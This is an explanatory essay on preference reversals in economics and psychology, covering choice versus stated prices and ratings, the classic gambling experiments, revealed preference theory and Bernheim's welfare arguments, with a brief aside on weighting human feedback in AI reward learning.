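# Whether choices should count for more than ratings and stated prices as the measure of what people prefer

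## What happens when people choose one option but price or rate another higher?

Since the late 1960s, experimenters have found that people will choose one of two options and then, an hour later, put a higher price on the other. Economists who value public projects and firms that set prices need to know what people prefer, so they have to decide which answer counts. The traditional view in economics is that the choice does.

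Engineers who train AI systems on human feedback must also decide how much weight to give choices and ratings when the two conflict. A reward learner, an AI system that infers a score for outcomes from this feedback and then acts to raise it, may receive a comparison that favours one answer and ratings that favour another.

### Four ways of asking

Psychologists call a way of asking for a preference a response mode. Four of them matter most:

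- Choice: picking one option from two or more.
- Rating: scoring an option on a scale, usually on its own.
- Pricing: stating the sum of money that one judges as good as an option, or the lowest price at which one would sell it.
- Matching: adjusting one feature of an option until it is as good as another option.

Standard theories of choice assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer give the same preference order. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore also set a higher minimum selling price on A, as Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman explain in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990, reprinted 2006). A preference reversal occurs when two ways of asking put the same two options in opposite order.

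Choices can conflict with the preferences implied by matching, a task in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good. In 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two programmes for controlling pollution on a beach. Some subjects saw both programmes in full and chose one. Others saw the second programme with one figure missing and did the matching task. Subjects who matched should prefer the second programme if its real figure was better than the one they wrote down. Of the 104 people who chose, 48% took the first programme, but only 12% of the 170 who matched gave answers that favoured it, according to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018).

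### Two bets

Most of the research concerns gambles. For example, a safe bet offers 28 chances in 36 of winning $10, and a long shot offers 3 chances in 36 of winning $100. On average they pay nearly the same, $7.78 and $8.33. Most people choose the safe bet, and most ask a higher price for the long shot.

To see why this is a problem, suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then sets her lowest selling price at $7 for the safe bet and $15 for the long shot. Her prices imply that she would rather keep the long shot than take $14 for it, and that $7 is exactly as good to her as the safe bet. She would surely rather have $14 than $7, so she must prefer the long shot, which she turned down. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review of the early research, sets out this argument formally and lists the ways to avoid the contradiction. Her preferences might be circular. She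 might not always prefer more money to less. Or she might evaluate the same bet differently when she prices it and when she chooses, which would violate procedure invariance.

Such a person is also open to exploitation. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, described the trick, which economists call a money pump. A seller can sell her the long shot for $15, offer to swap it for the safe bet, which she likes better, and then buy the safe bet from her for $7. She now owns neither bet and is $8 poorer, and the seller can begin again.

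People who sell things habitually ask for more than they would accept, so her $15 may be higher than her true minimum. Experimenters guard against this with a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The subject owns a ticket for the bet and names a minimum price, and a random device then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the subject sells at the offer; otherwise the subject plays the bet. Subjects who name too high a price risk losing an offer worth taking, and those who name too low a price risk selling for less than the ticket is worth to them, so the best policy is to name the true value.

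### How the effect came to light

Lichtenstein and Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, predicted reversals before they observed any. In a 1968 study, they had noticed that people's prices for bets depended mostly on the sums of money involved, while their choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities. Ratings of attractiveness also depended mostly on the probabilities, so pricing was the exception for gambles. They reasoned that if this was right, people offered a safe bet and a long shot should choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher.

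In the first of the 1971 experiments, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in pairs of imaginary bets and, after about an hour of other work, named selling prices for the same bets one at a time. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, in which someone chooses the long shot but prices the safe bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Indifference does not explain the pattern, because the students rated their preference for the safe bet about as strong when they later reversed it (an average of 3.10 on a four-point scale) as when they did not (3.06).

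The effect shrank when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked another group for the most they would pay for each bet, because people name lower prices to buy a bet than to sell it, especially a long shot. The effect appeared again in a third experiment, in which 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They gave each answer three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. When asked afterwards about a price that made no sense given the odds, one student replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29".

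Students in a laboratory may not take small gambles seriously, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the next experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a roulette wheel and a professional dealer (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). The 44 people who finished the game played with their own money, using chips worth 5 to 25 cents, and one of them lost $82.75. In the analysed choices between favourable bets, players chose the safe bet 229 times. In 185 of those cases (81%), they later put a higher price on the long shot.

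The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, which players could pay to avoid. Someone who enjoys gambling might ask inflated prices to keep the tickets and play, but with losing bets that motive would work against the predicted reversals. The reversals still appeared, in the opposite direction from those with winning bets. Of the 112 times that players chose the long shot, they judged it the worse of the two bets 85 times when pricing. The analysis left out 182 of 530 pairs of answers, mostly because the player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other, so this part of the evidence is thinner.

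### Economists try to make it go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe that any of this applied to economics. They said they designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". Their complaints about the earlier experiments were reasonable. Most of the bets were imaginary. The 14 students who did play for money won or lost points, and learned only at the end how much the points were worth. And subjects who play every bet get richer or poorer along the way, which could change their attitude to risk.

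Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real money, with one decision, drawn at random at the end, determining the payment. According to Braga, 56% of the safe choices in the flat-fee group conflicted with the prices, compared with 70% in the group playing for real money. A second experiment avoided the language of selling and asked subjects for the exact sum that would leave them indifferent, but the rate of reversals barely changed.

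Other researchers also tried to eliminate these reversals, but none succeeded. In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the nominal prizes by a hundred and got reversals down to 45% of safe choices, compared with 67% for the same bets in the Grether and Plott experiment. The same year, Reilly put the subjects' cash on the desk in front of them before they began. This seems to have reduced reversals somewhat, though he changed other things at the same time.

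In 1990 Tversky and colleagues cited a "substantial body of evidence" that people rank gambles differently when they price them than when they choose between them. The table gives the reversal rates from the three 1971 experiments and from the casino, as percentages of all pairs of answers. In a standard reversal, the subject chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher.

| Experiment | Safe bet chosen | Safe bet priced higher | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
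|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, selling prices | 51.0 | 11.6 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, buying prices | 53.2 | 38.8 | 27.1 | 12.7 |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real play, selling prices | 57.1 | 29.8 | 32.1 | 4.8 |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, Las Vegas, favourable bets | 47.3 | 14.3 | 38.2 | 5.2 |

In every row, the difference between the first two columns equals the difference between the last two, apart from rounding. This follows from arithmetic, because consistent people count equally in both of the first two columns and only reversals can make those columns differ.

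Gambles are not a special case. In an experiment in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people mostly chose a smaller payment within a few months over a larger one about two years away, but those who had to value the payments in today's money put the larger, later one higher. (Valuing them in days of delay removed the conflict, a clue to its cause.)

Mistakes alone will produce some reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated from the other answers in their data that mistakes would have made the two kinds of reversal about equally common, but one kind was far more common. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) use a model in which people also differ in taste and choosing may be noisier than pricing. They collected 323 earlier experiments, and in 72% of them the subjects looked more cautious in their choices than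 in their prices. Even so, under the strictest assumptions of their simplest tests, they could not rule out stable preferences plus noise in about 80% of the experiments. Under those assumptions, the evidence against that explanation is a clear majority for one option in choices and for the other in prices. In the first experiment of 1971, the safe bet won 51% of the choices and only 12% of the price comparisons, but 51% is too close to half to count as a clear majority.

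Records that link each person's choices to their prices allow a sharper test. Using such records, and also assuming that tastes and errors are normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People were more cautious when choosing than when pricing in only about half of the groups. So the conflict between choosing and pricing looks real, but its direction seems to depend more on the kind of bet than the early experiments suggested.

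### What "choice has priority" can mean

Faced with such a conflict, many economists would go with the choice. There are three different claims they might be making.

Choices may count for more by definition, if preferring A to B simply means choosing A over B when both are on offer. A price that ranks B higher then measures something other than preference. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce took a similar approach in his own theory, studying preferences through choices and leaving aside judgements such as prices.

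The claim that choices should count for more may instead be about accuracy. On this view, a person has a preference before anyone asks, and choices measure it more accurately than prices do. Freeman and colleagues argued in 2019 that choices are the "gold standard", and inferred that a list of prices must be biased where it conflicts with them. Many psychologists reject the assumption that the preference already exists, and hold that people form it while they answer.

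Finally, the claim may be about authority. On this view, when governments, doctors and trustees have to act on other people's behalf, they should give the most weight to what those people choose, or would choose.

A choice can define what someone prefers, serve as evidence of what she wants, or guide what others should do for her, and it can be a good guide to one of these but not another. Suppose a woman in a casino picks the long shot because she has misread the card and thinks it wins 13 times in 36. If preference is defined as what someone chooses, she prefers the long shot, and there is nothing more to find out. But her pick is poor evidence of what she wants, and a price she worked out later with the right odds would be better evidence. The dealer may still be right to play the bet she named, since it is her money. Now suppose she read the card correctly and loves long shots, but the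 stake is her rent. Her pick is excellent evidence of what she wants, but her brother, who manages her accounts at her request, could accept that and still refuse to place the bet.

If preferring an option just means choosing it, a choice cannot misreport a preference. Anyone who adopts this definition therefore gives up the claim that choices are the most accurate evidence of preference, or at least leaves it with little content.

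No experiment can refute a definition, but reversals make it harder to apply the definition of preference as what people choose. Under the selling procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, a woman who names $15 for her ticket commits herself to keeping it rather than taking any lower offer, so her price is itself a set of choices. In several experiments collected by O'Donoghue and colleagues, some subjects faced a choice between two gambles by itself, while others faced the same choice as one row in a list of similar ones. Subjects generally took the safer option more often when the choice stood alone. Both answers are choices, so the definition gives no way to decide which one shows what people prefer.

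## Why do economists give choice priority?

Economists have defended giving choice priority in two main ways. The older defence is that preference is defined by choice. The newer one comes from Douglas Bernheim, who argued in 2016 that policymakers should defer to people's choices even if those choices don't come from stored preferences.

### Preference as a pattern in choices

In the 1930s most economists explained what people buy by assuming that they rank goods in order of preference. Nobody could observe the ranking, and Paul Samuelson thought this made it a weak foundation for economics. In 1938 he tried to do without it, using only conditions on behaviour. For example, if a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she should not buy B on another day when she could afford A. Economists call this approach revealed preference theory.

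Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics, but his approach did not get rid of preferences for long, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. In 1950 Houthakker showed that a stronger version of Samuelson's conditions has exactly the same implications for demand as the theory of rankings. In 1967 Afriat showed how to turn a finite record of consistent purchases into a utility function, which scores every basket so that the shopper always buys the highest-scoring one she can afford. Economists now use such functions to summarize choices and to predict ones they have not observed.

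Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, took this approach furthest. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, summarise their view as holding that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories are the same if they predict the same choices. Gul and Pesendorfer also equate welfare with choice, so that A is better for someone than B if she would choose A over B.

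Economists who give choice priority argue that a psychologist's theory based on ratings or brain scans adds to economics only if it predicts new choices, and that economists can then test it by observing those choices. On this view, ratings may inspire a theory but cannot test it. If a casino player picks the safe bet but rates the long shot higher, her rating is useful to an economist only if it helps predict what she will pick next.

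The economist Colin Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replied that Gul and Pesendorfer had merely defined economics to exclude such evidence, and that nobody can debate a definition. He also described a study in which he and his colleagues measured how much people disliked bets with unknown odds. People who disliked them less had less activity in one region at the front of the brain. From this trend, the researchers calculated that people with no activity there would score 0.85 on their measure. They then tested patients with damage to that region, whose choices gave a score of 0.82. The scans had helped the researchers predict the patients' choices, although Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that the researchers still needed those choices to test the prediction.

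Dietrich and List object that no science fixes its evidence in advance. Physicists postulated particles long before anyone could detect them, and psychologists gave up the rule that only behaviour counts as evidence. A theory also doesn't have to be about the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up broken pots to learn how people lived, and economists can likewise study choices to learn what people want. In 1955, John Harsanyi had already listed a person's choices and her expressions of satisfaction as two indicators of how much good a situation does her. On Dietrich and List's argument, economists can use ratings as evidence about preferences. Dietrich and List leave open how much ratings should count against a choice, and they deliberately set questions of welfare aside.

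### A machine that chooses

Schipper (2009) examines welfare through a thought experiment in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* A black box selects x when it could have had y. If welfare is the same thing as choice, whatever is inside the box is better off with x. If the box were then revealed to contain a machine, most economists would feel tricked and withdraw that conclusion, even though the machine's choices had not changed.

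Any person's choices from a finite set of options form a finite list, so a programmer can build a machine that reproduces them. No experiment on those choices can distinguish the person from the machine. Economists who think only the person has welfare must therefore be relying on something other than choices.

Schipper proved that no general procedure can determine, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of consistency conditions. This matters for readers who would say that a machine has welfare as long as its choices are consistent. In the proof, he takes an arbitrary computer program and builds a machine that first runs the program and, if the program finishes, then makes consistent choices. The machine satisfies the conditions only if the program finishes. A procedure that could check every machine would therefore also reveal whether any given program finishes, which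 Alan Turing proved no procedure can do.

The theorem matters less in practice than the thought experiment. The difficulty comes entirely from machines that never answer. If a machine answers every question, an observer can check its choices, because a finite set of options allows only finitely many questions.

### Choices and beliefs

Philosophers have mostly rejected revealed preference theory. Amartya Sen was an early critic, and Daniel Hausman has long argued that we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believed. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam will choose later.

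Defining preference as choice also means that preferences can't explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same as choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". He thinks preferences are mental comparisons that take into account everything people consider relevant.

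Several philosophers have recently defended the theory. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that the objections about explanation rest on a view of explanation that economists should reject. On the alternative view, a theory explains facts by showing that many of them fit a few patterns, and a summary of choices can do that without naming a cause.

According to Beck, Thoma doubts that people have mental states detailed enough to be the preferences in economic models. Someone might drink coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. A model of her choices has to distinguish the two kinds of day. But on an ordinary morning she just wants coffee, and doesn't think of herself as preferring coffee on days without important meetings. Beck replies that the coffee drinker's preference could be the whole mechanism that produces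 these choices, including the parts she is unaware of.

Thoma deals with the problem of belief by describing the options as the chooser sees them. On that description, Sam chose what looked like avocado. The description should include every feature that would change the person's choice if she believed it was present or absent, but economists do not have to say why the feature matters to her. Beck objects that these are the features she cares about, so the description still includes her motives without calling them motives.

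Even if Thoma is right, to say what Sam chose, economists need to know what Sam believed, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. They would then be using evidence other than choices, but only to describe the options, and they still could not use a rating to override a choice.

Beck points out that an economist who defines preference as choice in her work can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her tastes. The definition covers a technical term, so by itself it gives doctors and governments no reason to provide what people choose. To give them a reason, economists need an argument about what is good for people.

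### Bernheim's argument from purpose

Bernheim offers such an argument. He doubts that there is anything for choices or ratings to be accurate about, so his argument does not depend on choices being more accurate. Someone can be worried about money and irritated by a mosquito bite while enjoying a good wine, and have no overall sense of how well off she is. When she has to choose something or answer a question about her life, she weighs these things on the spot, and the weights may depend on the circumstances. Bernheim takes this idea from psychologists' work on constructed preference.

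If people construct both their choices and their ratings, economists need some other reason to favour choices. Bernheim's argument goes as follows:

1. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being, because it is her life and only she knows how it feels.
2. She forms an overall judgement only when she needs one, and she forms it for a particular purpose.
3. Someone acting on her behalf should defer to that judgement only if his purpose matches hers.
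4. Economists who advise on policy want to select the option that most benefits the people affected.
5. When people choose for themselves, they are also trying to select what benefits them most.
6. When people rate their happiness, they are trying to answer a question.

Economists should therefore base their judgements of welfare on choices. This conclusion depends mostly on the third step, which gives different weight to two answers that are equally constructed.

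Bernheim illustrates the difference with a woman called Norma, who says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda but takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her answer and her choice are consistent, because she understood "happier" to mean how she would feel at the party, leaving out the drive. Serving her wine because of her answer would not help her.

Bernheim argues that asking a broader question would not fully solve the problem, because it brings in more of what matters to a person but does not determine how much weight each thing gets. If someone had asked Norma which drink would be better for her, all things considered, she would presumably have said soda. But the weights behind her answer would still depend on what she associates with the words. For example, if her parents used to tell her how satisfied she must feel after finishing something difficult, she may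 give too much weight to achievements when asked about satisfaction. A researcher could ask her to weigh things as she would when choosing, but then her answer matters only as a guide to her choice. Otherwise the researcher has to defend some other standard of what is good for her.

People may also have reasons to shade their answers. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and James Andreoni, people rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Very few gave their present happiness a score below 4, but many gave such scores to times in the past. The researchers asked one group how happy they would be after some misfortune, and another group how happy they would say they were. The second group gave higher scores. (Bernheim also doubts that people use such scales in the same way on different occasions.)

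The fifth step is open to question because Norma may have taken the soda for the sake of other people on the road. Her choice would then show what she thought best overall, which is not always what is best for her.

Bernheim's argument puts choices above ratings and prices for imaginary bets, but not above prices with real consequences. A person who says what she thinks an imaginary bet is worth is answering a question. But a binding selling price is itself a set of choices, so naming one has the same purpose as picking between tickets.

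Some choices look more like answers to questions. In a pairwise comparison, the form of choice most used in training AI systems, someone says which of two outputs is better. A paid rater who will never use either output is not choosing for her own benefit, so Bernheim's reason for deferring to choices does not apply to her.

### When a choice is a mistake

Bernheim does not ask economists to respect every choice. In another of his examples, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. Bernheim calls her judgement about the boxes indirect, because she wants a box only for what is in it. Her judgement about the fruit is direct if she wants the fruit for its own sake. He argues that behavioural economists have found many faults in people's indirect judgements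 but none in their direct ones, and that an economist who thinks Norma likes bananas too much just has different tastes.

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim avoids this circularity by defining a mistake as a choice a person makes because she misunderstands her options or their consequences, given the information she has, and would make differently if she understood them. Suppose Norma takes a yellow box instead of a red box of apples, forgetting that the yellow one contains pears. If she likes pears more than apples, she has not made a mistake, because she would have taken the yellow box anyway. Regret alone does not show that she made a mistake either, since "I wish I had picked the red box" may mean only that she has changed her mind. If she says "I forgot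 there were pears in this one," that shows she misunderstood her options.

In 2015, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi applied the definition to a course on compound interest. They had people value pairs of investments that paid the same but were described differently. For example, one might be described as $10 that grows 6% a day for 15 days, and the other as $24 paid in 15 days, which is the same sum to within a few cents. Someone who would pay up to $12 for the first and $18 for the second, and who fails a test on compound interest, has probably undervalued the first by $6.

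People who took the course understood compound interest better and valued the complicated investments more highly, but their decisions were no better overall. They had responded to the motivational parts of the course and not to the explanations, so they raised their valuations indiscriminately. The study measures what an investment is worth to someone by the most she would pay for it. Bernheim treats that price as a summary of her choices about whether to buy.

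Bernheim would also use ratings, to predict what people would choose if they had the chance and understood the consequences. People cannot choose how likely an oil spill is, for example, and those deciding where to live may misjudge how they will feel about a long commute. Researchers can combine questions about happiness and life satisfaction with physical signs such as blood pressure, so they do not have to decide which question is the right one. Bernheim cites experiments in which predictions from a combination of measures had much smaller errors than ratings taken at face value.

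Ratings can therefore count for more than an actual choice. If commuters turn out to be miserable, their ratings may show what they would have chosen with full knowledge better than their choice of house does. But to make such predictions, researchers need data on how ratings relate to choices among people who understood their options. Where nobody makes an informed choice of the relevant kind, researchers have to assume that the same relationship holds, and they cannot check this directly.

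### Quick and trivial choices

Bernheim distrusts survey answers partly because thinking takes effort and people have little reason to make that effort. The same is true of many small choices, including choices between bets for a few cents in an experiment. A shopper in a hurry who takes the nearest box of cereal may just want to get out of the shop, and may not have considered which cereal would benefit her most. But carelessness is unlikely to explain preference reversals entirely, since experimenters still found them after raising the stakes.

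Bernheim recognises that people often rely on habits and rules of thumb, some of which lead to mistakes by his definition. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know traffic comes from the right. People also tend to pick options near the top of a list. If eye-tracking showed that they had not looked at the rest, economists would have reason to disregard those choices.

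If the hurried shopper knows what is in every box, she has misunderstood nothing, so by Bernheim's definition she has made no mistake and her choice counts. But the third step of his argument gives no reason to defer to that choice, because she was not trying to work out what would benefit her.

Bernheim sets a high standard for excluding choices. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found in 2009 that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax, and they treated purchases under the ordinary labels as mistaken. Bernheim objects that shoppers knew about the tax, as the researchers' own survey showed, and that the new labels might have changed what people cared about at that moment. By his standard, the researchers needed to show that people were not thinking of the tax when they bought under the ordinary labels.

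If choices deserve deference because they are purposeful, though, economists should also ask whether the person had a reason to think about the choice, and testing whether the person understood it will not show this.

### When choices conflict with each other

A person's choices can conflict even when none of them is a mistake. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way to judge welfare without deciding which of the conflicting choices shows what the person prefers. They separate what she chooses from the frame, meaning the conditions that concern the act of choosing and not the thing chosen, such as the time of day or the order of the options. A car's colour, for example, is a feature of the car because it stays the same whoever picks it, while the time at which someone picks it is part of the frame.

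Under their unambiguous choice relation, A beats B if the person never chooses B when both are available, counting only situations that deserve deference. A situation (X, d) consists of a set of options X and a frame d. If she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B in these situations, neither beats the other.

This relation cannot be circular. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If someone offered her all three, she could not choose any of them, because each loses to another. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three claims must be false. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that any other relation that never ranks an available option above the one chosen ranks fewer pairs of options than this one.

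Bernheim gives the example of someone whose lowest selling price for an object varies between $3 and $5, depending on the frame. If all these frames deserve deference, economists can say that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. A policy that sells her the object for less than $3 makes her better off, and one that charges her more than $5 for it makes her worse off. At prices in between, economists cannot say whether she is better or worse off.

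This uncertainty sometimes makes little difference. In American workplace pension plans, many employees stick with whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default, as if changing it were extremely costly. Most explanations of this behaviour imply that the cost would look small in other frames. Yet Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov calculated in 2015 that the best default depends surprisingly little on which frame counts, because only people who change the rate bear the cost, and they already act as if it were low.

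A preference reversal can leave two options unranked. The woman in the earlier example picks the safe bet but prices it at $7 and the long shot at $15. The ticket is the same whether she gets it by picking or by pricing, so the response mode is part of the frame. An experimenter could let her pick one of the bets, and on another occasion ask her to price both and give her the one she prices higher. If she answers as before, she gets the safe bet the first time and the long shot the second. Each bet is chosen once while the other is available, so neither beats the other. Swapping the safe bet for the long shot would make her $8 better off according to her prices but worse off according to her choice.

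The selling procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak is more complicated, because it offers her only one bet at a time. At an offer of $10, her prices commit her to selling the safe bet and keeping the long shot. Combined with her original choice, this makes a circle: she takes the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over $10, and $10 over the safe bet. Finding out which of these preferences is ambiguous would require offering her both bets and the $10 together. If she took the long shot, the safe bet would no longer beat it. If she took the safe bet, it could still beat the long shot, but $10 would no longer beat it. So the relation may end up agreeing with her original choice, but it does not treat choosing as more reliable than pricing.

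Bernheim and Rangel consider several ways to rank more options by leaving some choices out. One is to count only choices between two options, which people may understand better. But this can make the rankings circular again, because the proof that they aren't circular relies on choices from larger sets. It also wouldn't clearly favour choosing over pricing, since the choices behind a selling price also involve only two options, a bet and a sum of money.

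Another way to decide which choices should count is to go with whatever the person chooses most often. They object that she may think most clearly in an unusual frame. They also argue that asking her which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is another choice made in a particular frame.

Economists do accept evidence that someone misunderstood her options. For example, people who name a selling price may not realise that it is binding. If tests showed this, and people changed their prices once they understood, economists could disregard the original prices and keep the choices.

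## Are stated prices the faulty measurement?

People can understand that a selling price is binding and still be bad at naming one. If pricing a bet distorts how people see the bet, economists have a reason to trust choices over prices that doesn't depend on defining preference as choice.

### Sorting the reversals

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky and colleagues looked for the distortion by adding, as an option, a sure sum of money between the two prices. The woman who chose the safe bet priced it at $7 and the long shot at $15. If her prices reflect her preferences, she should prefer the long shot to a sure $8, and a sure $8 to the safe bet. An experimenter can test this by offering her both choices.

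If she chooses as her prices imply, she takes the long shot over $8 and $8 over the safe bet. Because she also takes the safe bet over the long shot, her choices then form a circle, and the prices are not to blame. If she instead takes $8 over the long shot, her $15 price for the long shot was too high to fit her choices. If she takes the safe bet over $8, her $7 price for the safe bet was too low.

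Tversky and colleagues used 18 sets, each with two bets and a sure sum. They fixed the sums in advance, so the test covers only the 620 reversals in which the sum fell between the person's prices for the two bets.

| Long shot or sure sum? | Safe bet or sure sum? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Sure sum | Circular choices | 10.0% |
| Sure sum | Sure sum | Long shot overpriced | 65.5% |
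| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| Sure sum | Safe bet | Both | 18.4% |

In 84% of the cases, people had overpriced the long shot, with or without also underpricing the safe bet. This counted against theories that explain reversals by allowing circular preferences, such as regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden had applied to reversals in 1983.

The test can show that prices and choices disagree mostly about the long shot, but it can't show which are wrong. Tversky and colleagues warned against concluding that the prices were wrong and the choices right. By "overpriced" they meant only that the price was higher than the person's choices implied. Suppose the long shot really is worth $15 to the woman, and she makes a mistake when she takes $8 instead. Her answers would be the same as if her price were the mistake, and the test would still classify the long shot as overpriced.

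### Why prizes count for more in a price

Blaming the prices requires an independent reason to think that pricing distorts people's judgement. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested one in 1971. Someone pricing a bet, unlike someone choosing between two bets, starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it down for the odds, but not by enough.

Tversky and colleagues favoured a more general explanation called scale compatibility, in which a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the prize should matter more when people name a price than when they choose.

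This should happen even where nobody's preferences are involved. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested it on predictions in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*. They gave 77 students the 1986 market values, in dollars, of 12 large American companies and each company's rank by 1987 profits. Half the students predicted the companies' 1987 market values in dollars, and the other half predicted their ranks by 1987 market value. The most accurate student would win $75. Students gave the 1986 market value 64% of the weight when they answered in dollars but 32% when they answered in ranks. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

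A similar experiment suggests that adjusting from a starting point is not the whole explanation. Students saw pairs of pupils, one with the better grade in one course and the other with the better class rank in another. Some students predicted which pupil would get the higher grade in history, and others predicted which would get the higher rank. Nobody had to produce a number, so there was nothing to adjust. The first group still picked the pupil with the better grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% for the second group.

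For bets, scale compatibility predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not sums of money. Slovic and colleagues tested this by offering some bets with prizes such as cinema passes and a trip to Hawaii. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, mainly because the prices changed. People priced the safe bet above the long shot 54% of the time, compared with 33% for money prizes, but they chose it about as often (66%, compared with 63%). This is probably the best evidence that the distortion is in the prices.

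A rival explanation is that people price options one at a time but choose between them side by side, and a large prize might seem more impressive on its own. Tversky and colleagues tested this with delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When people named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in place of each one, their prices contradicted their choices in 52% of cases, almost always because they priced the later payment higher. Another group rated the attractiveness of each payment from 0 to 20, also one at a time, and their ratings contradicted their choices in only 11% of cases.

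So ratings seem to avoid the problem, at least for delayed payments. For gambles, though, other researchers found that ratings favour the safe bet even more strongly than choices do. Slovic and colleagues suggest that raters give the odds extra weight because a scale from 0 to 100 looks like a scale of probabilities. If they are right, ratings have their own distortion, which favours the same bet that choices do.

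Even matching depends on what people have to fill in. In an experiment with 200 students, some supplied a missing probability to make two bets equally good, and their answers favoured the safe bet 73% of the time. The others supplied a missing prize, and their answers favoured the safe bet about half the time. When students chose between the bets, they picked the safe one 76% of the time, although one might expect a figure between the other two because choosing involves no scale. Slovic and colleagues concluded that choosing must also involve a distortion, the prominence effect, which gives extra weight to the most important feature.

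In *Preference Reversals: Time and Again*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2016) had people rank bets without any mention of prices, and standard reversals became rare. In their account, reversals occur because people's evaluations contain random error, and one kind is more common than the other because of overpricing.

### One weight for choosing, another for pricing

Tversky and colleagues expressed scale compatibility in what they call a contingent weighting model, because the weight of each feature is contingent on how people answer. Suppose a bet offers a probability P of winning X dollars. People choose the bet with the higher value of

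log P + a log X

and put the higher price on the bet with the higher value of

log P + b log X.

The numbers a and b measure how much the prize counts relative to the probability. Scale compatibility implies that b is greater than a.

Take a safe bet with a 0.97 chance of winning $4 and a long shot with a 0.31 chance of winning $16. The model predicts that someone will choose the safe bet if

a < log(0.97/0.31) / log(16/4) = 0.823

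and will price the long shot higher if b is greater than 0.823. She therefore shows a standard reversal whenever a < 0.823 < b.

Suppose that a is 0.7 and b is 0.9. A sure sum is a bet with a probability of 1, so the model also gives each bet a value in money. The safe bet is worth $3.83 to her in her choices and $3.87 in her prices. The long shot is worth $3.00 in her choices and $4.35 in her prices. Pricing adds 4 cents to the safe bet but $1.35 to the long shot, because the difference between the two weights matters more the further P is from 1. She would take a sure $4 over either bet, and the diagnostic test would classify the long shot as overpriced.

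Tversky and colleagues estimated both weights for each of 179 people, and b was greater than a for 87% of them. But they estimated the weights from the same choices and prices that produced the reversals, so this result mostly restates the pattern in numbers. The predictions about companies and the bets with cinema passes are better evidence for the explanation.

The model also fits one part of the diagnostic test poorly. It implies that people overprice both bets, the safe one only slightly, but the test found that people underpriced the safe bet in about a quarter of the reversals.

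### Inferring values from repeated choices

One way to check whether stated prices are at fault is to find out what each bet is worth to a person without asking her for a price. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce (1990), in *The effect on the preference-reversal phenomenon of using choice indifferences*, had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money to find the sum at which they were indifferent. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, report that this made reversals less common, but the standard kind still predominated for two of the four pairs of bets. A second experiment, which disguised the procedure better, seemed to reduce the imbalance further, but it had only 21 participants.

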